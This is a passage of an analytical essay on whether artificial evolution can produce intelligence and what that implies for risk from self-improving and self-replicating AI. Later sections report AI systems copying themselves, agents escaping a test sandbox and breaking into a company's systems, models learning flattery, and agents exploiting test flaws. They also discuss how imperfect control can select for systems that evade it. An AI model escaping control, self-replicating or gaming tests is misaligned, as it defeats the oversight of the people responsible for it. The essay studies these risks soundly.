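Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time if they also carry out logical operations on numbers. In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues reported running 50 populations of 3,600 programs each for more than 10,000 generations. They rewarded nine operations, the hardest of which compares two numbers bit by bit to find where they match. It evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When only the hardest operation was rewarded, it did not evolve in any population. Programs could therefore build a complex ability out of simpler ones, but only when the simpler ones were rewarded too. Abilities beyond the nine operations earned no reward, and the programs did not go on to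 invent any.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* bases its claim about evolution's creative force in computers on these two systems. They show that selection can produce things the programmer didn't write. Nobody designed Tierra's parasites, and they appeared quickly in a tiny population. But the case for program evolution depends on inventions continuing, and a fast start isn't evidence that they will, because the easy inventions may have come first.

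### A test for continuing novelty

Geb, a system by the computer scientist Alastair Channon, may be an exception. Its original version had a square world that held at most 400 creatures, each controlled by a network of up to 20 artificial neurons. No fitness function scores the creatures. They fight and reproduce, and behaviors that work against other creatures spread. Following, fleeing and mimicking all evolved.

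*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported that Geb was the first artificial system of its kind to pass a statistical test for unbounded evolution. The test, devised by Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and others, tracks how long each component of a system, such as a gene, stays in use. Because useless genes can survive for a while by luck, the test compares the population with a "shadow" population that reproduces at random, and counts a gene as adaptive only if it lasts longer than luck would explain. To pass, a system must keep producing new adaptive genes, and its total record of adaptive success must keep growing. Earth's fossil record also passes the test, which earlier artificial systems had failed.

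The real and shadow populations diverge over time, which can distort the comparison. Channon therefore changed the test to reset the shadow population at every measurement, and Geb passed that version too.

Passing the test shows that new genes keep proving useful, but they need not make the creatures more capable. A long series of fighting styles, each effective against the one before, could pass even if none were more sophisticated than the first. The total can also keep growing after the number of different genes has stopped increasing, because useful genes stay in use for longer. No finite run can show that a trend will continue forever.

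In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon later measured complexity directly by counting the different genes involved in building a creature's neural network. He varied the size of the world and the maximum number of neurons, with 20 runs for each combination. Raising only one of these limits soon stopped increasing the complexity of the most complex creature. Raising both kept increasing it, but only logarithmically with whichever was lower, the maximum population or the maximum number of neurons.

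If complexity is proportional to the logarithm of the limit, doubling the complexity requires squaring the limit. A system that starts with a limit of 100 would need a limit of 10,000 to double its complexity and 100 million to double it again. Geb is a counterexample to the claim that artificial evolution always stops, but at that rate it wouldn't come close to general intelligence.

### Replicators from random code

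Ray and the designers of Avida started their runs with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with only random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In every round, the computer joined the programs into random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated the halves again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, and there was no fitness function.

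Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Only three runs in a thousand had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so the replicators were rarely present from the start. Switching off random mutation made little difference, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote one another.

The soup kept changing after replicators took over. In one run that was traced byte by byte, the first replicators spread, then zeros filled part of the soup, and then a new family of replicators took over. Another experiment used the instruction set of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Its first replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time and formed a small ecosystem of variants. They were usually replaced by sturdier programs that copied a whole block of memory with one instruction. As in Tierra, evolution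 mostly improved how programs copied themselves.

Two years later, members of the same team revised part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, instead of waiting for it to take over. They then compared the soup with simple random processes:

| Source of new programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
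|---|---|
| Pairs of programs rewriting each other | 5 million |
| New random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Random changes to 1% of bytes, all bytes equally likely | 440 million |
| Random changes to 1% of bytes, half of the new bytes instructions | 4.1 million |

Knierim and colleagues conclude that running programs in pairs is not an unusually powerful way to search, since well-tuned random changes find replicators at least as fast. Without that tuning, when all bytes were equally likely, random changes needed nearly 90 times as many programs as the soup did. People chose the better mix of bytes because they knew which bytes were instructions, and Deutsch warns about this kind of hidden contribution.

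Whichever process is faster, replicators in this language are easy to find. One random program in 29 million is a replicator, which is about as rare as guessing three particular bytes correctly. The replicators also didn't need to build on earlier successes. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from combining pieces that earlier copying had assembled, replicators still appeared, although they could no longer take over.

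*Computational Life* is therefore good evidence that evolution can start in a computer without a hand-written ancestor, at least in a suitable language, but it provides hardly any evidence about what evolution can build afterwards. The replicators also rely heavily on the software that runs them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with von Neumann's design, in which the machinery for building a copy is part of the replicator.

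### Fitness can rise without complexity

Bacteria in a laboratory flask provide a useful comparison with artificial-life systems, because they have everything that evolution on Earth required at the level of cells and genes. In 1988, Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. *Modeling mutations in bacteria and human tissues* (2016) describes how researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh sugar solution every day. The bacteria then multiply about a hundredfold, over six or seven generations, until the sugar runs out.

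Useful mutations were still appearing after more than 60,000 generations. The gains had become smaller, but in 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a curve with no upper limit fitted the rise in fitness better than one that levelled off.

The result prompted Langdon to run genetic programming for up to 100,000 generations in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017). Each program had six inputs and had to use two of them to determine which of the other four to output. This task has only 64 possible cases, so a program that gets them all right can't improve further. The programs kept growing anyway, and some reached more than a hundred million parts, although a person could write one that works with about a dozen. Langdon found no sign of reusable building blocks. Nearly all the extra code was bloat, which made the programs longer without making them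 do anything more.

A numerical task gave a different result, because a program can almost always get slightly closer to the correct numbers. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019), Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf report that better solutions typically turned up even towards the end of very long runs. Evolution in a computer can therefore keep improving programs for as long as there is something left to gain, but programs that approximate one formula more and more closely aren't acquiring new abilities.

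In bacteria too, fitness can rise without complexity rising. All twelve of Lenski's *E. coli* populations grew fitter over their first 2,000 generations, but they also lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, since their flasks contained none. The best-known new ability appeared after more than 31,000 generations, when one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in the solution all along. *E. coli* normally can't do this when oxygen is present. The bacteria already had a gene for taking in citrate, and a copying error placed a duplicate of it next to a genetic switch that is on when there is oxygen.

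Each of these populations grows to about 500 million cells a day, which adds up to more than four trillion births in 60,000 generations, or about 50 trillion for all twelve. Those births, in a very plain environment, produced many small refinements and one conspicuous new ability. An artificial-life run with a few billion births and a similar outcome has not clearly done worse than real evolution would. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because *E. coli* was already complex and well adapted in 1988, while simple programs should have had more easy improvements ahead of them. Still, a lack of new complexity in a small, plain world doesn't prove that the evolution in it is defective.

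### Too few organisms

If artificial-life systems are simply too small, larger and longer runs should produce more complexity with no other change to the system.

Artificial-life runs are small compared with biological evolution. Channon's runs of Geb took up to several years and involved billions of reproductions each. If a run had ten billion (10^10), Baum's estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures in the history of life would be 10^20 to 10^30 times as large. A million computers, each 10,000 times as fast as Channon's, would get through 10^20 reproductions in the same time, which is still at least ten billion times fewer than Baum's estimate.

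Baum's range depends on what counts as a creature. Yampolskiy quotes 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes alive today, so the bottom of the range is too low to include microbes, but it is about right for animals. If 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, as Cotra assumed, and a new generation replaces them about every twelve days, about 10^31 have lived since nervous systems appeared.

If these systems plateau because they are too small, their plateaus are almost no evidence against the argument, just like the failures of small genetic-programming runs. But the systems should then improve noticeably as they grow, and so far size has helped only a little. If Geb's complexity kept growing logarithmically with size, making its world 10^20 times larger would add only 20 times as much complexity as making it ten times larger. Small scale is probably part of the explanation, but supporters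 who rely on it alone would need a system whose complexity grows much faster with size than Geb's.

### Too little to adapt to

A population may also stop producing novelty because it has already adapted to all the challenges in its environment. In that case, a more varied environment should lead to more novelty even if the number of organisms stays the same.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that came close to a controlled test of this. The experiment started with 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs divided among 32 niches, each with its own formula for programs to calculate. Programs that got the right answers were much more likely to interact with a partner, but they still had to evolve their own way of copying themselves. In 5% of pairings, the computer drew the partner from the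 whole population, so that code could spread between niches.

Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and calculate quadratic and cubic formulas. When Cicala and colleagues isolated the niches from each other, no program evolved that could calculate anything harder than a linear formula. Too much mixing between niches was also harmful. They then gave the whole population one formula at a time, which put 32 times as many programs on each task. These populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

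The linked niches helped because programs that had evolved for one formula became starting points for others. The best order for the formulas wasn't obvious in advance. When Cicala and colleagues trained the whole population on one formula after another, from easy to hard, the programs did poorly on the harder ones. Training in an order copied from the family trees in the linked niches worked much better. This fits the Avida result and POET's success with obstacle courses that nobody had planned as a series.

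It is the best evidence for any of the explanations, since the variety of tasks changed while the computing power stayed the same. However, people chose all 32 formulas. In nature, organisms continually create new challenges for one another, and Tierra's parasites and Geb's fighters did this too. But their worlds offered only a few ways for one creature to affect another, so the arms races soon stopped producing anything new.

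If artificial-life systems plateau because their environments aren't varied enough, the plateaus count only moderately against the argument. The known remedy is a more varied environment, but simulating one would require more computation.

### No room for new kinds of individual

The way a system represents its organisms can also limit how much novelty it produces. If it does, a larger population or richer environment should not raise the limit, but changing the representation should shift it.

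In experiments by Cicala and colleagues, the first replicators to take over needed all 32 of their bytes for copying. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because the programs had no space left for calculation. The number recovered when replicators evolved that needed only a few bytes for copying. In another version, the computer did the copying, so programs could use all their space for the task, and these populations solved more of the hard formulas. Cicala and colleagues name the 32-byte limit as one reason the populations did not solve even more.

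A language can even prevent evolution from starting. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried their soup with SUBLEQ, a language that has a single instruction but can in principle express any program. Their shortest hand-written replicator took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Replicators spread quickly when the researchers inserted one, but none arose spontaneously in billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, chance would need about 10^60 attempts. Some of the bytes could probably vary, but chance would still need vastly more attempts than it would to get three bytes right. SUBLEQ and the soup's original language can express the same programs, but they differ in how easily random changes reach the useful ones.

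In nature, new kinds of individual have also formed when old ones combined, as when single cells became animals. In most artificial-life systems, only single programs can reproduce, so a group of programs can't become an individual in its own right. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, first published in 2019, removes this restriction by assigning a fitness to groups of any size. It does this with a hash function, a formula that turns any description into an arbitrary-looking number. In Sayama's simulations, the number of distinct replicating groups kept rising at a steady rate, and the groups gradually became larger. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) continues this work, looking for minimal models of growing complexity.

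This supports the claim that a fixed kind of individual limits novelty. It also shows that novelty means little without function. In Hash Chemistry, the formula happens to give large groups high fitness, but they can't do anything that smaller groups can't.

Using human language is another way to escape a narrow representation. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents that run on language models share a world without any set objective. They can express almost anything, but they start with a vast amount of human knowledge, so their inventions are not evidence about unguided evolution. *TerraLingua* also raises a problem shared by all these experiments. Researchers usually have to decide in advance what to measure, and real novelty may appear where they didn't think to look, so some plateaus could be partly due to failures to measure it.

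If representation causes the plateaus, they are strong evidence against evolving intelligence in the languages people have tried, but weaker evidence against evolving it in a better one. Code in the languages tried so far may also be more fragile than genomes. Supporters would have to find a better language, and faster computers wouldn't produce one unless the language itself could evolve.

### A missing principle

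The remaining possibility is that artificial evolution leaves out something essential. If so, every system should stall, regardless of its size, its environment, or how well it represents organisms. No experiment has come close to testing this, because none has combined a large scale with a rich environment and a flexible representation.

Proposed missing ingredients can be tested individually. Taylor and colleagues suggest that digital worlds need a more principled treatment of energy and matter. Cicala and colleagues tried a simple energy penalty that made programs less likely to interact the longer they computed. Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer, and a few used one of their inputs to distinguish tests from interactions with a partner. But the penalty did not change how often the populations solved their tasks, which is mild evidence against energy as the missing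 ingredient. However, penalizing running time captures little of real physics, where organisms are made of matter that others can eat.

The case for a missing principle is weaker because ordinary changes have let several systems progress further before they plateaued. Programs evolved on linked tasks went from straight lines to cubic formulas, and raising the limits in Geb made its creatures more complex. If one missing principle explained all the plateaus, these changes shouldn't have helped much. But the gains were small, and something unknown may still prevent further progress. If so, the plateaus count very strongly against the argument from biological evolution, and any estimate of the computation required would be meaningless until someone identified what was missing.

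A series of ordinary limits explains the results so far better than a single unknown one. When researchers raise one limit, the system improves until it reaches the next. The plateaus are therefore weak evidence against the claim that unguided evolution can produce general intelligence in a computer, but stronger evidence against the assumption that computing power alone would be enough. In these experiments, people had to identify the limit holding evolution back and remove it, which more computing power would not have done.

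## What the argument implies for risk from self-improving AI

Writers who worry about self-improving AI, meaning AI that helps make itself or its successors more capable, have used evolution to support three claims. Some infer that people could create general intelligence without understanding it. Some infer that self-improvement could be abrupt, because the last stage of human evolution looks abrupt. Others warn that already capable AI systems could begin to evolve, with selection favouring those that escape human control. The shortage of computing power and the plateaus in artificial life are strong reasons to doubt that blind search could create intelligence, but they hardly matter if the evolving systems are intelligent from the start.

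### Intelligence that nobody understands

If random variation and selection were enough to produce general intelligence, whoever ran the process would end up with a program that did well on their tests, but they wouldn't know how it worked. A program that shared its makers' aims could get the same scores as one that had only worked out what the tests rewarded. People also couldn't count on having a theory of intelligence, and whatever it might teach them about safety, before they had a generally intelligent program.

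Unguided program evolution would be a serious worry if anyone had enough computing power to run it at the necessary scale. Even a cut of ten orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor would leave 10^31 FLOP, enough for 20,000 training runs of Grok 4's size. An organisation with that much computing power would have good reason to use it on methods that already work. Unguided evolution would probably produce general intelligence first only if those methods stalled for a long time while computers kept improving.

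The safety problem also arises without blind evolution, because people are already making capable systems that they can't explain. Engineers understand gradient descent, the calculus-based procedure that trains today's neural networks, but only a little of what the finished network does internally.

These systems are also better evidence than evolution that people can build general intelligence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can complete half the time. Its estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code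 the company merged in May 2026. That is the company's own figure, and writing code is only part of research.

To base a forecast about computers on human evolution, we have to make assumptions about luck, computation, the environment and the fragility of code. We need far fewer assumptions to base one on trained systems, because they already run on computers that people can afford, and anyone with access can test them. We still have to judge whether more of the same work will fix their remaining weaknesses, but we can observe whether it does.

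Evolution is still the only known case of general intelligence arising without an existing general intelligence to learn from, whereas language models learned from human writing. This difference matters for the theory of program evolution but much less for risk, because AI companies already have that writing.

### Whether human evolution shows that progress could be abrupt

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines what returns a mind would get from using its intelligence to improve itself. He treats human evolution as one of the few relevant pieces of evidence.

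Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated about six million years ago. That is only 1% of the time since nervous systems appeared, yet the practical difference between the two species is enormous. A large brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy and makes birth dangerous, so selection should have stopped enlarging it if the benefits had stopped outweighing these burdens. Yudkowsky infers that the benefits of further improvements to the brain didn't diminish steeply over this range. Natural selection produced these improvements under roughly constant pressure, whereas a self-improving AI would become better at finding improvements. If constant pressure produced steady progress, he reasons, growing pressure should produce accelerating progress.

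His conclusion depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If an AI twice as capable works twice as fast on its successor, and improvements stay equally hard to find, its capability grows exponentially. If improvements become twice as hard to find each time its capability doubles, it grows by the same amount each year. The fossil record provides evidence about this difficulty only over a threefold or fourfold change in the size of one kind of brain, and none about the difficulty beyond human level.

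The practical difference between people and chimpanzees is also a poor measure of how much the larger brain contributed. People with brains like ours have existed for around 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. Most of what makes humans powerful today came from knowledge that accumulated over generations, long after the brain had reached its present size.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope based a reply on this in his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with. According to Pope, human evolution involved two learning processes that ran at very different speeds. Evolution adjusted the genome once a generation, perhaps forty times in a thousand years, while each brain learned throughout its life. At first, nearly everything a brain had learned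 was lost at death. Once our ancestors could pass on a large amount of knowledge through language and imitation, each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned, and progress became much faster.

AI training has no close counterpart to that slow outer process. Gradient descent adjusts the network directly, and each adjustment builds on the last. Developers can then copy the finished network as often as they like. Training therefore doesn't keep discarding a large store of learning that a single change could suddenly preserve.

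Pope's reply works well against the analogy, but it doesn't rule out abrupt progress for other reasons. He accepts that AI systems could speed up AI research. Present systems also have a small version of the human bottleneck. An AI agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps) may build up a good deal of information about a company's software during a long session, then lose it when the session ends. Developers are working on this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, mention Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a run. Better memory could bring a noticeable jump, but most of the information such an agent uses is already in the trained network, so the jump should be much smaller than the one that followed human language.

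In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth would keep accelerating for long. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, just as fish in a pond get harder to catch once the easiest ones are gone. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they had to put in vastly more money and labour. He also points out that one bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the remaining tenth can't shrink at all, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.

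Thorstad applies this to Chalmers's claim that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Turing, whose advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Yudkowsky's evidence has the same limitation, because a rapid gain over one stretch of evolution doesn't show that the next gain would be as easy.

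Thorstad's evidence that performance grows slowly is less convincing. He cites work finding that exponential increases in computing power gave only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad also invited his opponents to find a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's task lengths now do, doubling about eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. However, computing power and the number of researchers grew over the same period, so this doesn't show that AI was driving its own improvement.

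### Whether present feedback loops sustain themselves

Researchers can try to measure how much AI systems now contribute to making better ones, instead of arguing from the evolution of brains. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use economic models to work out how large that contribution would have to be for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training computation.

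Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. By one simple measure, matching the 2019 language model GPT-2 took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019. Efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

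s + a × b > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements is s, the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities is a, and the effect of those capabilities on the rate of new improvements is b.

The threshold is one because if efficiency and the amount of improvement per year both double, the percentage growth rate stays the same. If the left-hand side stayed at 0.8, the growth rate would fall to a quarter of its initial value by the time efficiency had risen a thousandfold. At 1.2, the growth rate would quadruple over the same rise.

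Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate, measuring capabilities with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work suggest that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, ten points would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly fourfold increase required.

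On this estimate, current feedback loops don't sustain themselves. The estimate is weak evidence about the near future, because it rests on uncertain reports of how much time engineers save. Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the return has been increasing. Even below the threshold, progress can be very fast while companies keep adding computers and researchers. If the return passes 15%, the acceleration could still end when human judgement, data or computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. AI could also become much better at a narrow kind of work, such as optimising training code, without improving as quickly at anything else.

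None of these figures comes from evolution, and a better understanding of human ancestry wouldn't improve them. Cunningham and colleagues would rather have data from AI companies, including how quickly algorithms improve internally and what share of technical advances AI produces.

### Selection on systems that are already capable

Evolution can also be dangerous without creating intelligence, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, new versions retain features of earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. He argued that competition between companies would favour selfish systems, which gain influence and resources at people's expense.

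Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry developed the idea in *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in PNAS in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to animals. The abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. To evolve this way, systems must reproduce, pass on their features, vary, and differ in how well they spread. A language model could pass on its internal numbers, its instructions or its stored memories.

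Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the criterion, and whichever systems are good at spreading become more common. Tierra is their model of an ecosystem. Its programs stopped producing new kinds of ability, which is evidence against intelligence evolving this way, but parasites and cheats appeared early. An AI that already writes software would only need to evolve tricks like these.

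They think breeding carries risks as well. Breeding sugar beet for more sugar didn't make the plants any better at escaping from farms, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may be what an AI needs to deceive people and avoid control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that a species needn't be intelligent to manipulate another. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

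AI could also evolve faster than organisms do. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems can pass on what they have learned, combine parts of different models, and use language models to write useful changes. Because this variation would be guided, the process could succeed where random changes to code fail. Its success would therefore be very weak evidence about unguided evolution.

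Müller and colleagues mainly propose controlling how AI systems reproduce. A person would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would treat modified and merged models as genetic material and record where each part came from. Routine tests for deception would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want control over reproduction to be absolute, because imperfect control selects for systems that can escape it.

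That demand is probably too strong. Suppose each copy of a program makes 50 more, and defenders delete 99% of them. Each program then leaves half a surviving copy on average, so the population shrinks. A variant that defenders catch only 90% of the time would leave five surviving copies and spread rapidly, but it has to arise before the population dies out. If a thousand programs escape, they will have about a thousand surviving descendants in total. If one surviving copy in a million is such a variant, the chance that one appears is about 0.1%. If one in a thousand is, the chance is about 63%.

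Imperfect control can therefore work against random mutation and still fail against an AI that designs its own ways to avoid detection. Müller and colleagues are right to worry more about capable systems, but control doesn't have to be perfect to provide a lot of useful protection. Large AI models also need expensive chips, which limits where they could run undetected.

### Domesticated or feral

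The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI systems could evolve but doubts that they are close to doing so dangerously. He and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They argued that people have domesticated AI, because companies, customers and regulators want obedient, helpful systems and selection therefore favours those traits. In their view, evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. They agree, however, that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it went "feral", reproducing and competing without supervision.

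Boudry's letter in PNAS in July 2026, *Domesticated, not feral*, applied this to Müller and colleagues. The letter condensed his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which takes up one of their main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its self-modified versions reproduce only if they do well on programming tests that people chose. The five properties that Rana and Singh want regulators to check show what separates it from a feral system:

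| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Replicates without a person's help | Yes, but only within the experiment |
| Passes on its features | Yes, through its code |
| Varies | Yes, because a language model rewrites the code |
| Undergoes selection | Yes, by tests that people chose |
| Can act on the outside world | Very little, because it runs in isolation |

Müller and colleagues had already answered the domestication argument. They argued that anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer publishes the weights, so even if the developer bred it to be docile, later users might select for keeping people's attention or evading filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by many breeders with different aims. Dogs and crops also came from many separate decisions, and the variety of breeders' decisions makes it less likely that every lineage would become selfish.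 If a criminal breeds an AI for fraud, the danger comes from the criminal's aims.

Human choice isn't the same as blind selection, but the difference matters less when people choose a trait that happens to be correlated with escape from human control. For example, if a platform keeps whichever AI agents earn the most money, and agents that copy themselves onto extra machines earn more, selection will favour copying even though nobody asked for it.

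Boudry also points out that chess programs became far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so greater skill gives it no way to resist its owner. General agents write code and use computers, and those skills help them escape.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare failures. A simple calculation supports them. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a catastrophic failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses.

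Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that it is risky to select AI systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work, but says that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by behaviour and appearance, and knew nothing about genetics. This is true, but dogs had much less power to cause harm. The concern also isn't specific to evolution, because it applies to any AI system that people test without understanding, including one that engineers trained once and never changed.

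Müller and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the threat is near. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI systems had replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and Air and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models had broken into computers and copied themselves there. These results undermine any assumption that self-copying is far off, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show an evolving population. According to The Brighter Side of News, their April paper also said that known agents weren't capable of full self-replication and that people still provided the maintenance AI systems need. Copying a model to a new machine is easier than keeping it running there for months while people try to remove it.

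If some AI systems did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. He thinks docile AI systems would help hunt the feral ones. But people write most of the improvements to computer viruses, whereas a capable AI could write its own at any hour and on thousands of machines. The comparison with parasites is also only partly reassuring, because a fungal disease has contributed to the extinction of dozens of amphibian species.

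The two sides are closer in practice than their letters suggest. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people shouldn't wait for full scientific certainty before acting to prevent serious harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for delaying genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness in children. Yet he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, because millions of generations of competition and selection could make them very harmful. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon the danger could arrive and how bad it could get.

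Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, because regulators can't enforce a distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone defines where one ends and the other begins. The rules they propose, such as that no agent should acquire cloud computing by itself and that developers should be able to revoke every copy, are clear but aren't measurements. Epidemiologists already use a suitable measure, the average number of new cases each case causes. For AI agents, it would be the average number of lasting copies each copy makes when people try to stop it. If that number were above one, the population could grow.

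A commenter on Boudry's essay cites an incident as proof that domesticated AI can turn feral. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the commenter, the attack continued over a weekend without human intervention. The incident is good evidence that people can lose control of AI agents, but it didn't involve Darwinian evolution in the wild, because the agents weren't descended from others that had survived by escaping. A regulator who watched only for evolving systems would have missed it.

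### Goals that differ from what selection rewards

Some arguments about the aims of advanced AI also draw on evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but few people make that their aim in life. We want food, sex, friendship and status, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably, but contraception now lets us have sex without having children. If selection for leaving descendants produced minds with other aims, training an AI to behave well might also produce a system with other aims, which behaves well only in situations like those in its training.

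Pope and others object that evolution had much less control over human goals than developers have over a network. Genes can't contain a finished set of values. They build a brain and its systems of pleasure and pain, and a person's values then develop through decades of experience. Gradient descent directly adjusts the internal numbers that produce a network's behaviour, and developers can inspect the results, change the training and try again. Evolution also couldn't make our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model is trained on many descriptions of what people value.

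Boudry goes further and denies that present AI systems have goals in the sense that animals do. An animal's drives persist in every situation because they helped its ancestors survive, whereas a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. *Instrumental succession* (2026) likewise warns against expecting engineered systems to behave like products of evolution. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that AI will want to survive or dominate. It gives less reason to dismiss the risk that an agent will pursue its assigned task in a harmful way, because the agent needs no lasting desire of its own to do that.

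So the human case shows that a mismatch between selection and goals is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often training will cause one. Trained systems provide better evidence on this question too. Language models learn to flatter because human raters reward it, and trained agents sometimes exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task it was meant to measure. Researchers can also train similar models in different ways and compare what they do, which nobody can do with human evolution.
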